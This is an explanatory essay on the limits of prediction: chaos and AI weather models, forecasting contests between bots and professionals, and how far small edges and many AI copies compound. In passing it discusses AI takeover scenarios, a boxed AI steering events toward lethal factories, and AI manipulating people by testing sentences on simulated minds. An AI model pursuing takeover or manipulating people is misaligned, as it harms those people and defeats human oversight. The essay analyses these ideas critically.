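In pinball, a forecaster can predict one more bounce by measuring five times more precisely, up to a physical limit. More precise measurement also extends forecasts in the three-equation model of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Six years later, he proposed that the atmosphere is harder to predict. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that in certain fluids, two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

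Air moves on many scales at once. Errors in the position of a storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within it double faster, and errors in the eddies within the clouds double faster still. A forecaster who measures the storm perfectly but misses the eddies will soon be wrong about the clouds, and then about the storm.

In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller swirls, but errors in the swirls that are still missing grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only three and a half days. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before. Even with infinitely small boxes, the model could give good forecasts for only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

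The ratio of a half is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. If each gain were 90 per cent of the last, the gains would add up to 70 days. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory that guarantees the eventual loss of predictability does not give its rate. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) instead traces the well-known figure of two weeks to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days.

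No one has shown that the true equations of fluid flow set a fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. Palmer connected this question to the Clay Institute's prize problem on those equations. OpenAI's September proof that solutions can break down doesn't by itself show that ordinary weather has such a limit.

Some researchers have also questioned the mechanism. Lorenz's model used equations for two-dimensional flow, and *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes this as part of the main objection to the model. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) found that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many scales can make the largest motions more predictable. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the largest scales, which suggests that large-scale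 errors may often be a bigger problem for forecasters than very small disturbances.

### Weather forecasting by AI

A conventional weather model calculates the motion of the air from the laws of physics. A machine-learned model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later, and forecasters feed its output back in to predict further ahead.

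In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the best conventional weather forecasting system on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute (AI World, *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't*, 2026). Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues report in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) that machine-learned models have outperformed the leading physics-based ones for up to ten days ahead. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

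*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports the computing time that different weather models needed for one task. Huawei's Pangu-Weather needed 16 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour). The physics-based model ICON needed 2,900 core-hours at a similar resolution and 1.3 million at a resolution fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly.

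Experts had doubted that forecasting from past data could work at all. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how one state leads to another, and can apply what it learned from an event in one region to a similar event elsewhere. As with protein folding, the apparent limit came from one method rather than from the problem itself.

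But AI has so far barely extended the forecast horizon, though it has made forecasts take far less computation. Forecasters commonly call a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather stays above 0.6. By this standard, Pangu-Weather's forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days, and Selz and Craig describe its accuracy as only slightly better than that of the leading conventional model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that machine-learned models also do badly on extremes more severe than any in their training data.

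### Testing the two-week limit

Researchers can look for the butterfly effect by running a model several times from very slightly different starting states. If Lorenz was right, tiny differences should grow much faster than large ones, and each further reduction in their size should extend the forecast by less and less.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) compared six machine-learned weather models with ICON, a physics-based model. They started each model's runs with differences a thousandth the size of the uncertainty in today's weather measurements. In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the variance between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where rain and storm clouds were forming. None of the machine-learned models reproduced this. In some, the differences grew slowly from the start. In others they grew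 faster, but because of numerical noise spread across the map, and in two of them this faster growth disappeared when the models ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

They then varied the starting error in ten steps, from today's level down to a thousandth of it, and measured how long each forecast stayed within a fixed tolerance.

| Model | Limit as the starting error shrinks |
|---|---|
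| ICON (physics-based) | 12–13 days |
| GraphCast on graphics chips | About 15 days, caused by noise |
| GraphCast on ordinary processors; NeuralGCM on graphics chips | About 17 days, caused by noise |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | No sign of a limit |

In ICON, returns began to diminish once the starting error fell below about a tenth of today's. If errors double in about a day, the horizon formula gives roughly three more days of prediction for that first tenfold improvement. Even perfect instruments would add only a few days beyond that. This is the best evidence for a limit near two weeks, but it comes from a simulation, and the finest version of ICON needed too much computing power to include in this part of the test. In other physics-based simulations reviewed by Vonich and Hakim, the limit was about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

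The newest machine-learned models generate many possible forecasts rather than one. Chen and colleagues tested four of these models and concluded that they too reproduce the rapid growth of small errors poorly, but the evidence comes mainly from one of them, a version of NeuralGCM. Its small-scale differences had room to grow but did not grow rapidly. In the other three models, the differences were already about as large as they could get at the start, so they could not have grown much.

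Hassanzadeh and colleagues think neural-network weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors spread. The networks learn the average effect of these motions on large-scale weather, but not the rapid error growth they cause. The researchers trained 12 identical networks on data of varying detail from a simplified mathematical atmosphere. Those given the most complete data behaved most like the true system, but forecast its large-scale motion about seven times worse than those given the coarsest data. Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and has no butterfly effect, while the version that moves one hour at a time shows something like the effect and gives useful forecasts for 2.0 days. The hourly version also feeds its own errors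 back 24 times as often, which may explain part of its shorter forecast range.

A neural network that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect can't reliably show how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. This concern applies to the most striking claim against the predictability limit, which Vonich and Hakim based on GraphCast.

The researchers tested whether any starting state would have led GraphCast to a good forecast several weeks ahead. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and compared the forecast from each with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made them, and repeated the process hundreds of times. GraphCast's training data ended in 2015, so the network had not been trained on 2020 weather. But the search for starting states used the actual weather of the following 14 days, or 32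 days in a smaller set of 61 cases, information that a real forecaster would not have.

The improved starting states cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In the 32-day group, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than chance for 33, so nearly all of this skill lay within the period whose weather data the search had already used. Forecasts in the 14-day group remained better than ordinary ones until about day 30. This is consistent with the conventional limit, under which anyone who knows the weather up to day 14 should be able to forecast roughly another two weeks.

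There are other reasons for caution. When Vonich and Hakim put the improved starting states into Pangu-Weather, the benefit peaked at 21 per cent on day four, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast on the same day. The average correction, which a forecaster could apply without knowing the future, reduced GraphCast's error by only 1 to 2 per cent. They said they had no way to find the right starting state in real time. Still, they argued that the simplest explanation was that large-scale weather is predictable for a month and small-scale errors affect it only weakly. Selz and Craig considered the physics-based models more reliable on this question.

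A later experiment weakened the case for a longer limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted the network instead, again using the later weather as a guide. Changing 1,536 numbers for each forecast cut the ten-day error by 71 per cent, and changing about 90,000 cut it by 86 per cent, as much as the improved starting states had. If adjusting either the starting state or the network works equally well, the improvement doesn't show which of them caused the original error. Some of the improvement may also be overfitting, meaning that the adjustments fit only one particular stretch of weather. Vonich and Hakim now write that they are less certain that their 30-day result points to a longer natural limit.

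They also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well. The corrected starting states then reduced the error by 31 per cent in GraphCast and 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. This suggests that today's estimates of the starting state contain real, fixable errors. Fixing them might add days to a forecast, but the experiment gives no reason to expect a gain of weeks.

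### Living with a horizon

Heninger and Johnson infer from examples like these that intelligence has diminishing returns wherever a plan depends on a chaotic system. AI Impacts applies the point to stories in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. The change sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could plan that chain of events. But AI Impacts concedes that few people's worries about AI depend on such stories, and critics have three replies to the broader argument.

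First, averages often stay predictable even when details do not. We can forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the temperature on a particular day next July. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and count how many produce a storm to estimate its probability. Palmer describes how relief agencies now send food and medicine before a disaster when its estimated probability passes an agreed threshold. AI models need less computing power, so forecasters can run many more forecasts.

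AI Impacts accepts this for simple chaotic systems but points out two exceptions. In some systems the averages drift unpredictably, and others can settle into one of several lasting patterns depending on how they start. Averages also don't help someone who needs a forecast for a particular day. An insurer can work with a 10 per cent chance of a hurricane, but a family deciding whether to evacuate would much rather know whether it will hit.

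Another reply is that sensitivity makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can change the outcome just as a tiny error can. Suppose a pinball player can nudge the ball after every bounce. To predict 100 bounces in advance, the player would have to know the starting position to about one part in 10⁷⁰, because the error grows fivefold with each bounce. To steer the ball through 100 bounces, the player only has to correct the error as it grows. One bit of information, the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question, halves the uncertainty, so undoing a fivefold growth takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. The total for 100 bounces is 232 bits, the same amount that the impossible measurement at the start would have had to provide, but an ordinary camera can supply it a few bits at a time.

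The player has to keep watching, though, because without new measurements the ball is out of control within a few bounces. The player also can't rely on one tiny push to produce a chosen result much later. If the push is smaller than the uncertainty about the ball's position, the uncertainty grows just as fast as the effect of the push and remains larger.

Steering the weather would take little information, at least at coarse resolution. The version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim used describes the atmosphere at one moment with about 5.4 million numbers, on a grid with points roughly 100 kilometres apart. If the error in every number doubled daily, offsetting that growth would take 5.4 million bits a day, which is less than a megabyte. Including clouds would add a great deal to this, because they are too small for the grid and errors in predicting them grow much faster. It would be harder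 to measure the air accurately all over the world and then push it in the right places.

In Vonich and Hakim's 2025 experiment, changes about as large as ordinary measurement errors, made everywhere at once, kept GraphCast's simulated weather close to a chosen course for weeks. The same changes did much less in Pangu-Weather, and changes calculated with an imperfect model would probably also do much less in the real atmosphere. Anyone trying to control the weather this way would have to keep measuring and correcting, which is why AI Impacts says that weather control, for example by seeding clouds, needs daily adjustment.

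Steering works very well when measuring and adjusting take few resources. For example, a neural network is trained through many small adjustments, and nobody has to predict the millionth one at the start. This is one reason why chaos doesn't obviously hinder a self-improving AI.

Finally, people can avoid chaos or remove it by design. Professional pinball players keep the ball out of the unpredictable parts of the table by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. An engineer can hold a pendulum upright by vibrating its pivot fast enough, without measuring the pendulum's position. This changes λ in the formula so that small errors shrink instead of growing. Sailors crossed oceans long before anyone could forecast a storm, because their ships only had to survive bad weather whenever it came.

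This reply works only for systems that people can choose or rebuild, and it can be expensive. A grower can put a roof over a field of tomatoes but not over all the wheat in Ukraine. A city that can't foresee floods has to pay for flood walls that it won't need in most years. A more intelligent designer would still have an advantage, since finding a cheaper wall or hardier wheat doesn't require forecasting next year's rain.

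AI Impacts also applies its argument to people. Because errors in neural activity can grow in less than a second, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. The group suggests that this would make people harder to manipulate, since an AI could not test thousands of sentences on a simulated person and pick the one that works. That would rule out one very powerful method of persuasion, but it offers much less protection against ordinary ones. Confidence tricksters, for example, don't need a simulation because they can watch how the victim reacts and adjust what they say next.

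## Forecasting human affairs and the value of a small advantage

Unlike weather forecasters, people who forecast elections, wars or a child's school results don't know which quantities to measure, and their predictions can change the outcome. Still, some are much better at it than others, and AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters.

### Missing facts, branching futures and people who react

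In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future if it knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and was vast enough to analyse them all. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, suspects in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) that Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* confused readers about what Laplace meant. Greater intelligence would help with the analysis, and perhaps with discovering the laws of nature. It would not supply the positions, and in human affairs most of the equivalent facts are missing. A minister may decide to resign and tell nobody, or a company's founders may fall out over dinner. Many of the facts that turn out to matter exist only in somebody's head, and others don't exist yet when the forecaster has to answer.

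*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) quotes an extreme case from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The chance of three boys was about one in eight, and nobody alive at the time could have known that their sex mattered.

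The number of possible futures also multiplies with each decision. If a plan depends on ten decisions by other people and each could go three ways, there are 59,049 possible sequences to prepare for. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that planners who face this kind of growth gain little from extra computation, and tests the idea on chess. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat, played itself to produce 100 mid-game positions, then looked for the best next move in each under different limits on how many board positions it could examine. The move it chose after a four-hour search of about 17 billion positions counted as the best. Stockfish was as likely to find that move after examining 8 million positions as after a billion. Beyond about half a million, each doubling of the search changed its choice only about 5 per cent of the time.

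People also react to forecasts. Suppose a traffic service announces how many of 1,000 drivers will use a bridge, and the number who then use it is 800 minus half the number announced. If the service announces 800, only 400 come. If it announces 533, about 533 come, so a clever forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction, provided that somebody has measured how drivers respond. In a financial market, the reaction removes the profit, because traders who believe a forecast buy or sell until the price reflects it. An opponent may also gain by being unpredictable. If someone plays rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die, even a superintelligence can't win more than a third of the rounds on average.

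### Lawrence's horizon and Sotala's reply

In a 2016 commentary on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Sotala also quotes, Lawrence argued that such difficulties probably limit how intelligent anything can be, since intelligent decisions rest on predictions. Simulating a complicated system exactly takes exponentially more computation as the system grows, so every forecaster has to simplify. The simplifications introduce errors that build up as the forecast runs forward and eventually overwhelm the prediction. More computing power then stops helping "because uncertainty dominates".

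Lawrence (2026) has since sharpened the comparison in *Information, Energy and Intelligence*. He likened the promise of a superintelligence singularity in 2025 to the promise of perpetual-motion cars in 1925, and asked whether both are impossible for the same fundamental reason. Engineers can use the laws of thermodynamics to calculate how efficient an engine can be, and therefore how much room for improvement is left. Lawrence's argument about prediction gives no such figure for human affairs, which weakens the analogy.

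Sotala makes nearly the same complaint. He accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked volunteers to estimate the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch or a Greek exit from the European Union. The best, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. Under the horizon formula for chaotic systems, tripling the horizon would normally take enormously better measurement. The superforecasters did it with public information and a few hours' work a day, which suggests ordinary forecasters were far from the limit.

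Sotala attributes much of the skill in forecasting to considering more ways in which an event could happen. When asked whether investigators would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, one superforecaster first checked whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. He then noticed that Israel was not the only possible poisoner, since Arafat also had Palestinian enemies, and that somebody could have contaminated the body after death. Each extra possibility made a positive test more likely. Klein estimated that human mental simulations usually hold about three causes and six steps. In one of his cases, a professor forecast Poland's move to a market economy fairly well using just inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. But unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, because the government was less ruthless about closing factories than it had said it would be.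 A computer could track thousands of causes and follow many lines of research at once, but it would still have had to guess how ruthless the Polish government would be.

Sotala also argues that a subject can become predictable when the forecaster improves. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. He suggests that individual people's behaviour may be next, since simple statistical programs have already judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. But inferring a personality that already exists and has left traces is different from predicting a person's future. Social scientists have directly tested whether people's futures can be predicted.

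### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around the year 2000, interviewing their parents repeatedly. Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used it to run a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams saw the answers for half the families, and the organisers kept back others to score the predictions.

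They scored each prediction by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average every time).

A perfect forecaster has an R² of 1, and one who always guesses the average has an R² of about 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is about 11 per cent smaller than if one guessed the average for every family, and at 0.05 it is 2.5 per cent smaller. Teams with elaborate machine-learning methods did only slightly better than a simple formula that used three facts about the mother and one earlier measurement related to the outcome.

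To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). Some causes were events after the age-nine interviews, which no earlier survey could have recorded. Others were circumstances that the survey did not cover or recorded too crudely to be useful. The researchers separated these causes from learning error, which arises when a method has too few examples to find the best rule. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so learning error may have been considerable. Better methods than those of the late 2010s might reduce it, but they could not reduce the error from the other causes. Sotala's optimism about predicting individuals therefore looks premature, at least for events six years away.

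### Engineers and chief executives

If forecasts are less accurate for more distant events, intelligence should be most valuable in decisions whose results arrive soon. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) build on this idea in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They argue that a sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin on events in the near future, but that this lead shrinks for later events and disappears past the prediction horizon.

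They distinguish work that can be judged on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, from strategies that can be judged only after they have played out. They expect AI to excel at the first kind. They then imagine a competition between two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage, because the world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans of move and counter-move to help much.

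For evidence from human careers, Barak and Edelman cite test scores that the Swedish army recorded for men who later entered various professions. Doctors averaged 7.4, about 1.2 standard deviations above the population mean. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Members of parliament averaged 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

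This is weaker than it looks. In the same data, the average rises with company size, from 5.8 for the smallest firms to 6.2 and then 6.7, as one would expect if intelligence mattered more when the stakes were higher. Only about one person in 740 scores three standard deviations above the mean, and few of those also have the experience, contacts and temperament that a board wants, so a board may choose a less intelligent candidate even if intelligence is useful. Sotala cites contrary evidence from a long-running American study of gifted children. About 1 per cent of the general population hold a patent, compared with 7.5 per cent of the most able quarter of the study's top-1-per-cent group and 19 per cent of a group selected at one in 10,000. Barak and Edelman could fairly reply that a patent is the kind of self-contained product for which they expect intelligence to be useful.

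One reader of their essay objected that it would have to rule out every long-range strategy, since an AI needs only one that works. Another noted that scientists also pursue long-range plans. Richard Hamilton sketched a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed it.

A bigger problem for Barak and Edelman's argument is that nobody has to fix a ten-year strategy in year one. An executive can revise the plan every month, like the pinball player who nudges the ball after each bounce, and so replace one hopeless long forecast with 120 shorter ones. Sotala makes this point about takeover scenarios, arguing that an AI could not write a master plan for every contingency but could react to events faster and better than its rivals, as a strong player does in a game too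 complicated to solve. Barak and Edelman's argument still applies to irreversible choices, such as where to build a dam.

It still applies to learning as well. They note that if each action in a long sequence carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching any reward to learn from shrinks exponentially. With a 1 per cent risk per step, a learner completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004 per cent of the time. Feedback along the way would reduce this problem, but a strategy whose results appear only after ten years provides little feedback.

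### AI forecasters draw level

Since 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus has pitted AI forecasting bots against professional forecasters it employs. Both answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus then combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and the ten best bots' forecasts into another.

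On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one team's probability for the actual outcome to the other team's. A lead of 20 points means that one team gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 per cent higher on average, for example 61 per cent where the other gave 50. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the professionals' lead in every round so far.

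| Round | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| May–August 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The latest lead corresponds to 50.13 per cent against 50, which is a statistical tie. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be several points better. The fall since 2025 is much too large for that margin to explain. In the spring round, which Wilson (2026) analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individual professionals remain hard to beat. Nine of the ten outscored every bot in the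 spring, and four did in the summer.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions open to people and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in August, when the summer Cup was still under way. With hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions, luck plays a large part in who comes first, so the comparison between teams is better evidence of skill.

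De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he had changed his mind. He explains that human judgement often fills in for research that would take too long. Part of what looked like wisdom about the world was therefore a way of coping with too little time. A bot can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic or following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

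### Why a tie with experts says little about the ceiling

The difference between two scores doesn't measure how good either is in absolute terms. Suppose both teams give each event in a set a 70 per cent chance, and so tie. If those events happen 70 per cent of the time and no obtainable evidence would separate those that happen from those that don't, nobody can do better. But if a closer look at public evidence would justify a probability of 90 per cent, a forecaster who took that look would beat both teams by nearly 12 points per question.

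There is also no reason for forecasting ability to stop improving at the level of human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar tie on a separate benchmark in July 2026, and it treats superforecasters as a reference point rather than a maximum. Chess programs also matched the best players before far surpassing them. De Neufville thinks the bots can still improve, partly because some of their faults are mundane. For example, they can't open certain web pages that people can read easily, and they sometimes make mistakes with probability.

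Other evidence suggests that there may be little room for improvement on some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current market price. Simply copying that price would have beaten 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August. None beat the price by enough to rule out luck once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were a bot and the median superforecaster. A market price already combines what many informed people know, so it is hard to beat, though not necessarily impossible. Still, if the best people and the best machines both do about as well as the market price, some of the remaining error is probably due to chance.

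These contests don't test Barak and Edelman's claim about long horizons. The spring questions opened and closed within about five months, which falls in the medium range where Barak and Edelman expect skill to help. The best-known evidence on long-range political forecasts is Tetlock's earlier study, which Kahneman and Klein describe. It took fifteen years and found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. No one will know for years whether today's bots can do better than those experts at long-range forecasts.

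### What a small edge is worth

Even if forecasting has a low ceiling, an AI just below it might still beat everyone else. Two premises of the eight-step complexity argument imply otherwise. The fourth is that a slight lead brings only slightly greater rewards, and the fifth is that these rewards make little difference in the long run. Gwern argues against both in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

He answers the fourth by pointing to competitions, where the reward depends much more on who is ahead than on the size of the lead. A horse that wins by a nose still takes the prize. Thin profit margins also make a small advantage valuable in business. If a delivery company spends 97 of every 100 dollars it takes in, cutting its costs by 1.5 per cent raises its profit by almost half.

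Against the fifth he uses a chess sum. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the best program of 2016, Komodo, had a rating of about 3358. Under the formula behind chess ratings, the program's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If that is the program's chance of winning each game, it loses about one game in 17. It would have to lose at least three games to lose a five-game match, and the chance of that is about one in 500, so it wins 99.8 per cent of matches. This calculation ignores draws, which count as half a point in an expected score. Allowing for them could make the match even more one-sided. For example, a program that won 88 per cent of its games and drew the rest would have the same expected score and never lose a match.

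Repetition works on much smaller advantages as well, provided that the games are independent.

| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 65% | 76% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 99.8% | Almost certain |

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* includes an example that counts against its own conclusion. It argues that extra search adds little, but then acknowledges that a player who finds a better move just 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. It also predicts that machines will take many jobs because of advantages that small.

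When the winnings can be reinvested, the edge compounds. A billion dollars that grows at 7 per cent a year instead of 6 is worth about a third more after 30 years. Small advantages also compound when success requires several steps to go well. Gwern suggests that scientific output may depend on the product of factors such as motivation, intelligence and creativity, in which case someone 10 per cent better at each of seven factors would produce almost twice as much.

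A small advantage is unlikely to change the outcome of a single decision. If a better adviser raises a government's chance of success in a war from 50 to 55 per cent, the advice changes the outcome one time in 20, and the government still has a 45 per cent chance of losing. The government would also struggle to find out whether the adviser was any good, since reliably detecting an advantage of that size takes nearly 800 comparable decisions. This supports Barak and Edelman's doubt that a company's board would hand its strategy to an AI on trust. The advice may still be worth taking, because the stakes in a war are high enough to make even a five-point improvement valuable.

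A small advantage also compounds only if its holder survives. A gambler who wins 55 per cent of even-money bets but stakes everything each time has about one chance in 400 of still having money after ten rounds. Rivals also respond to an advantage. An investor's edge shrinks as other people notice it and copy the trades, so a 1 per cent edge rarely lasts 30 years.

Gwern also argues from evolution. By his figures, a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each added neuron surely brought less than the one before, yet humans took over the planet. Barak and Edelman think the decisive advantage was instead the ability to pass knowledge on. They argue that hunter-gatherers had much the same brains as modern people, and that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more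 discoveries. Both explanations fit the history, but Barak and Edelman's hardly favours humans over AI, because software can pass on everything it has learned just by being copied.

### Many copies

Gwern objects that even machines no smarter than people could transform society by their numbers. A world-champion Go player emerges from millions of children and takes more than 15 years to train, but a champion program needs training only once, and then anyone with the hardware can run a copy. The complexity argument depends on the assumption that if each AI makes little difference, all of them together will also make little difference, which doesn't follow when there may be billions.

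Copies can also turn one-off gambles into repeated ones. A person with a 51 per cent chance of being right about a single deal does little better than a coin toss. If 10,000 copies each work on a separate deal with the same odds, their owner has about a 98 per cent chance of being right more often than wrong.

Copies of an AI help much less when they all work on the same question. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ, averaging n forecasts multiplies the error variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of copies reduces the typical error by only about 11 per cent. Combining different bots has also had limited benefits. In the spring round, Metaculus found that the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points and that teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and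 in the summer a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08 points.

The same correlation can undo the advantage of spreading bets across many deals. If a model wrongly rules out a fall in house prices, all 10,000 copies will make that mistake in 10,000 different deals, and their owner will in effect have placed a single very large bet.

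## What reasoning cannot learn without data and experiments

When 10,000 copies of a model share a mistake, more thinking can correct it only if the copies can work out the right answer from data they already have. Otherwise, somebody has to collect new data or run an experiment.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement* uses a hidden coin as an example of something reasoning alone can't reveal. If you flip a coin and hide it, the commenter can't know which side is up, and building a more intelligent successor wouldn't help. The commenter adds that people who expect recursive self-improvement don't deny this, but expect an AI to make better use of what is already available. For example, an AI that knows the axioms of mathematics hasn't drawn every conclusion from them, and probably no AI had watched all 100,000 years of video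 on YouTube when the comment appeared.

### Using data and adding to it

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) separates the two cases with a simple model, in which one of 1,024 closed boxes contains a ball. Naming the right box takes 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers can single out one box in 1,024. The boxes contain all of that information from the start, but it takes work to get it out. Opening half of them yields 5.5 of the 10 bits on average.

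A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits how much anybody can get out:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B).

Here M is the unknown fact or mechanism, D is the data, B is background knowledge, Y is the conclusion, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However clever the reasoning, the conclusion can't reveal more about M than the data and background knowledge do together.

The available data limits what reasoning can learn, but we can't tell from this how close anyone is to the limit. A 600-digit number completely determines its prime factors, yet people who can see every digit may be unable to find them. AlphaFold 2 needed both decades of measurements and a better way of using them.

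### Bounds on sealed programs

Two older results seem to set tighter limits on a machine that only reasons. Both concern Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to describe them is to list them.

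In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked whether a short program could learn to predict every pattern up to a high level of complexity. He assumed the program had unlimited data, memory and computing time, and counted it as successful if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

Legg proved that no such program exists. For any predictor, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is the opposite of the one it predicts, so it gets every digit wrong. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each answer. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of roughly n or more. Legg also showed that some predictor with a complexity only slightly above n can learn all of these sequences.

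This limit applies to learning all complex sequences, and Legg points out that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex ones. If a sequence starts with a billion random digits and continues with nothing but zeros, a program that always predicts zero will be right about every digit after the first billion. In his proof, the sequences that defeat a predictor are designed to do so. An opponent with a copy of the predictor might behave like that, but proteins and storms don't adapt to defeat whoever is predicting them.

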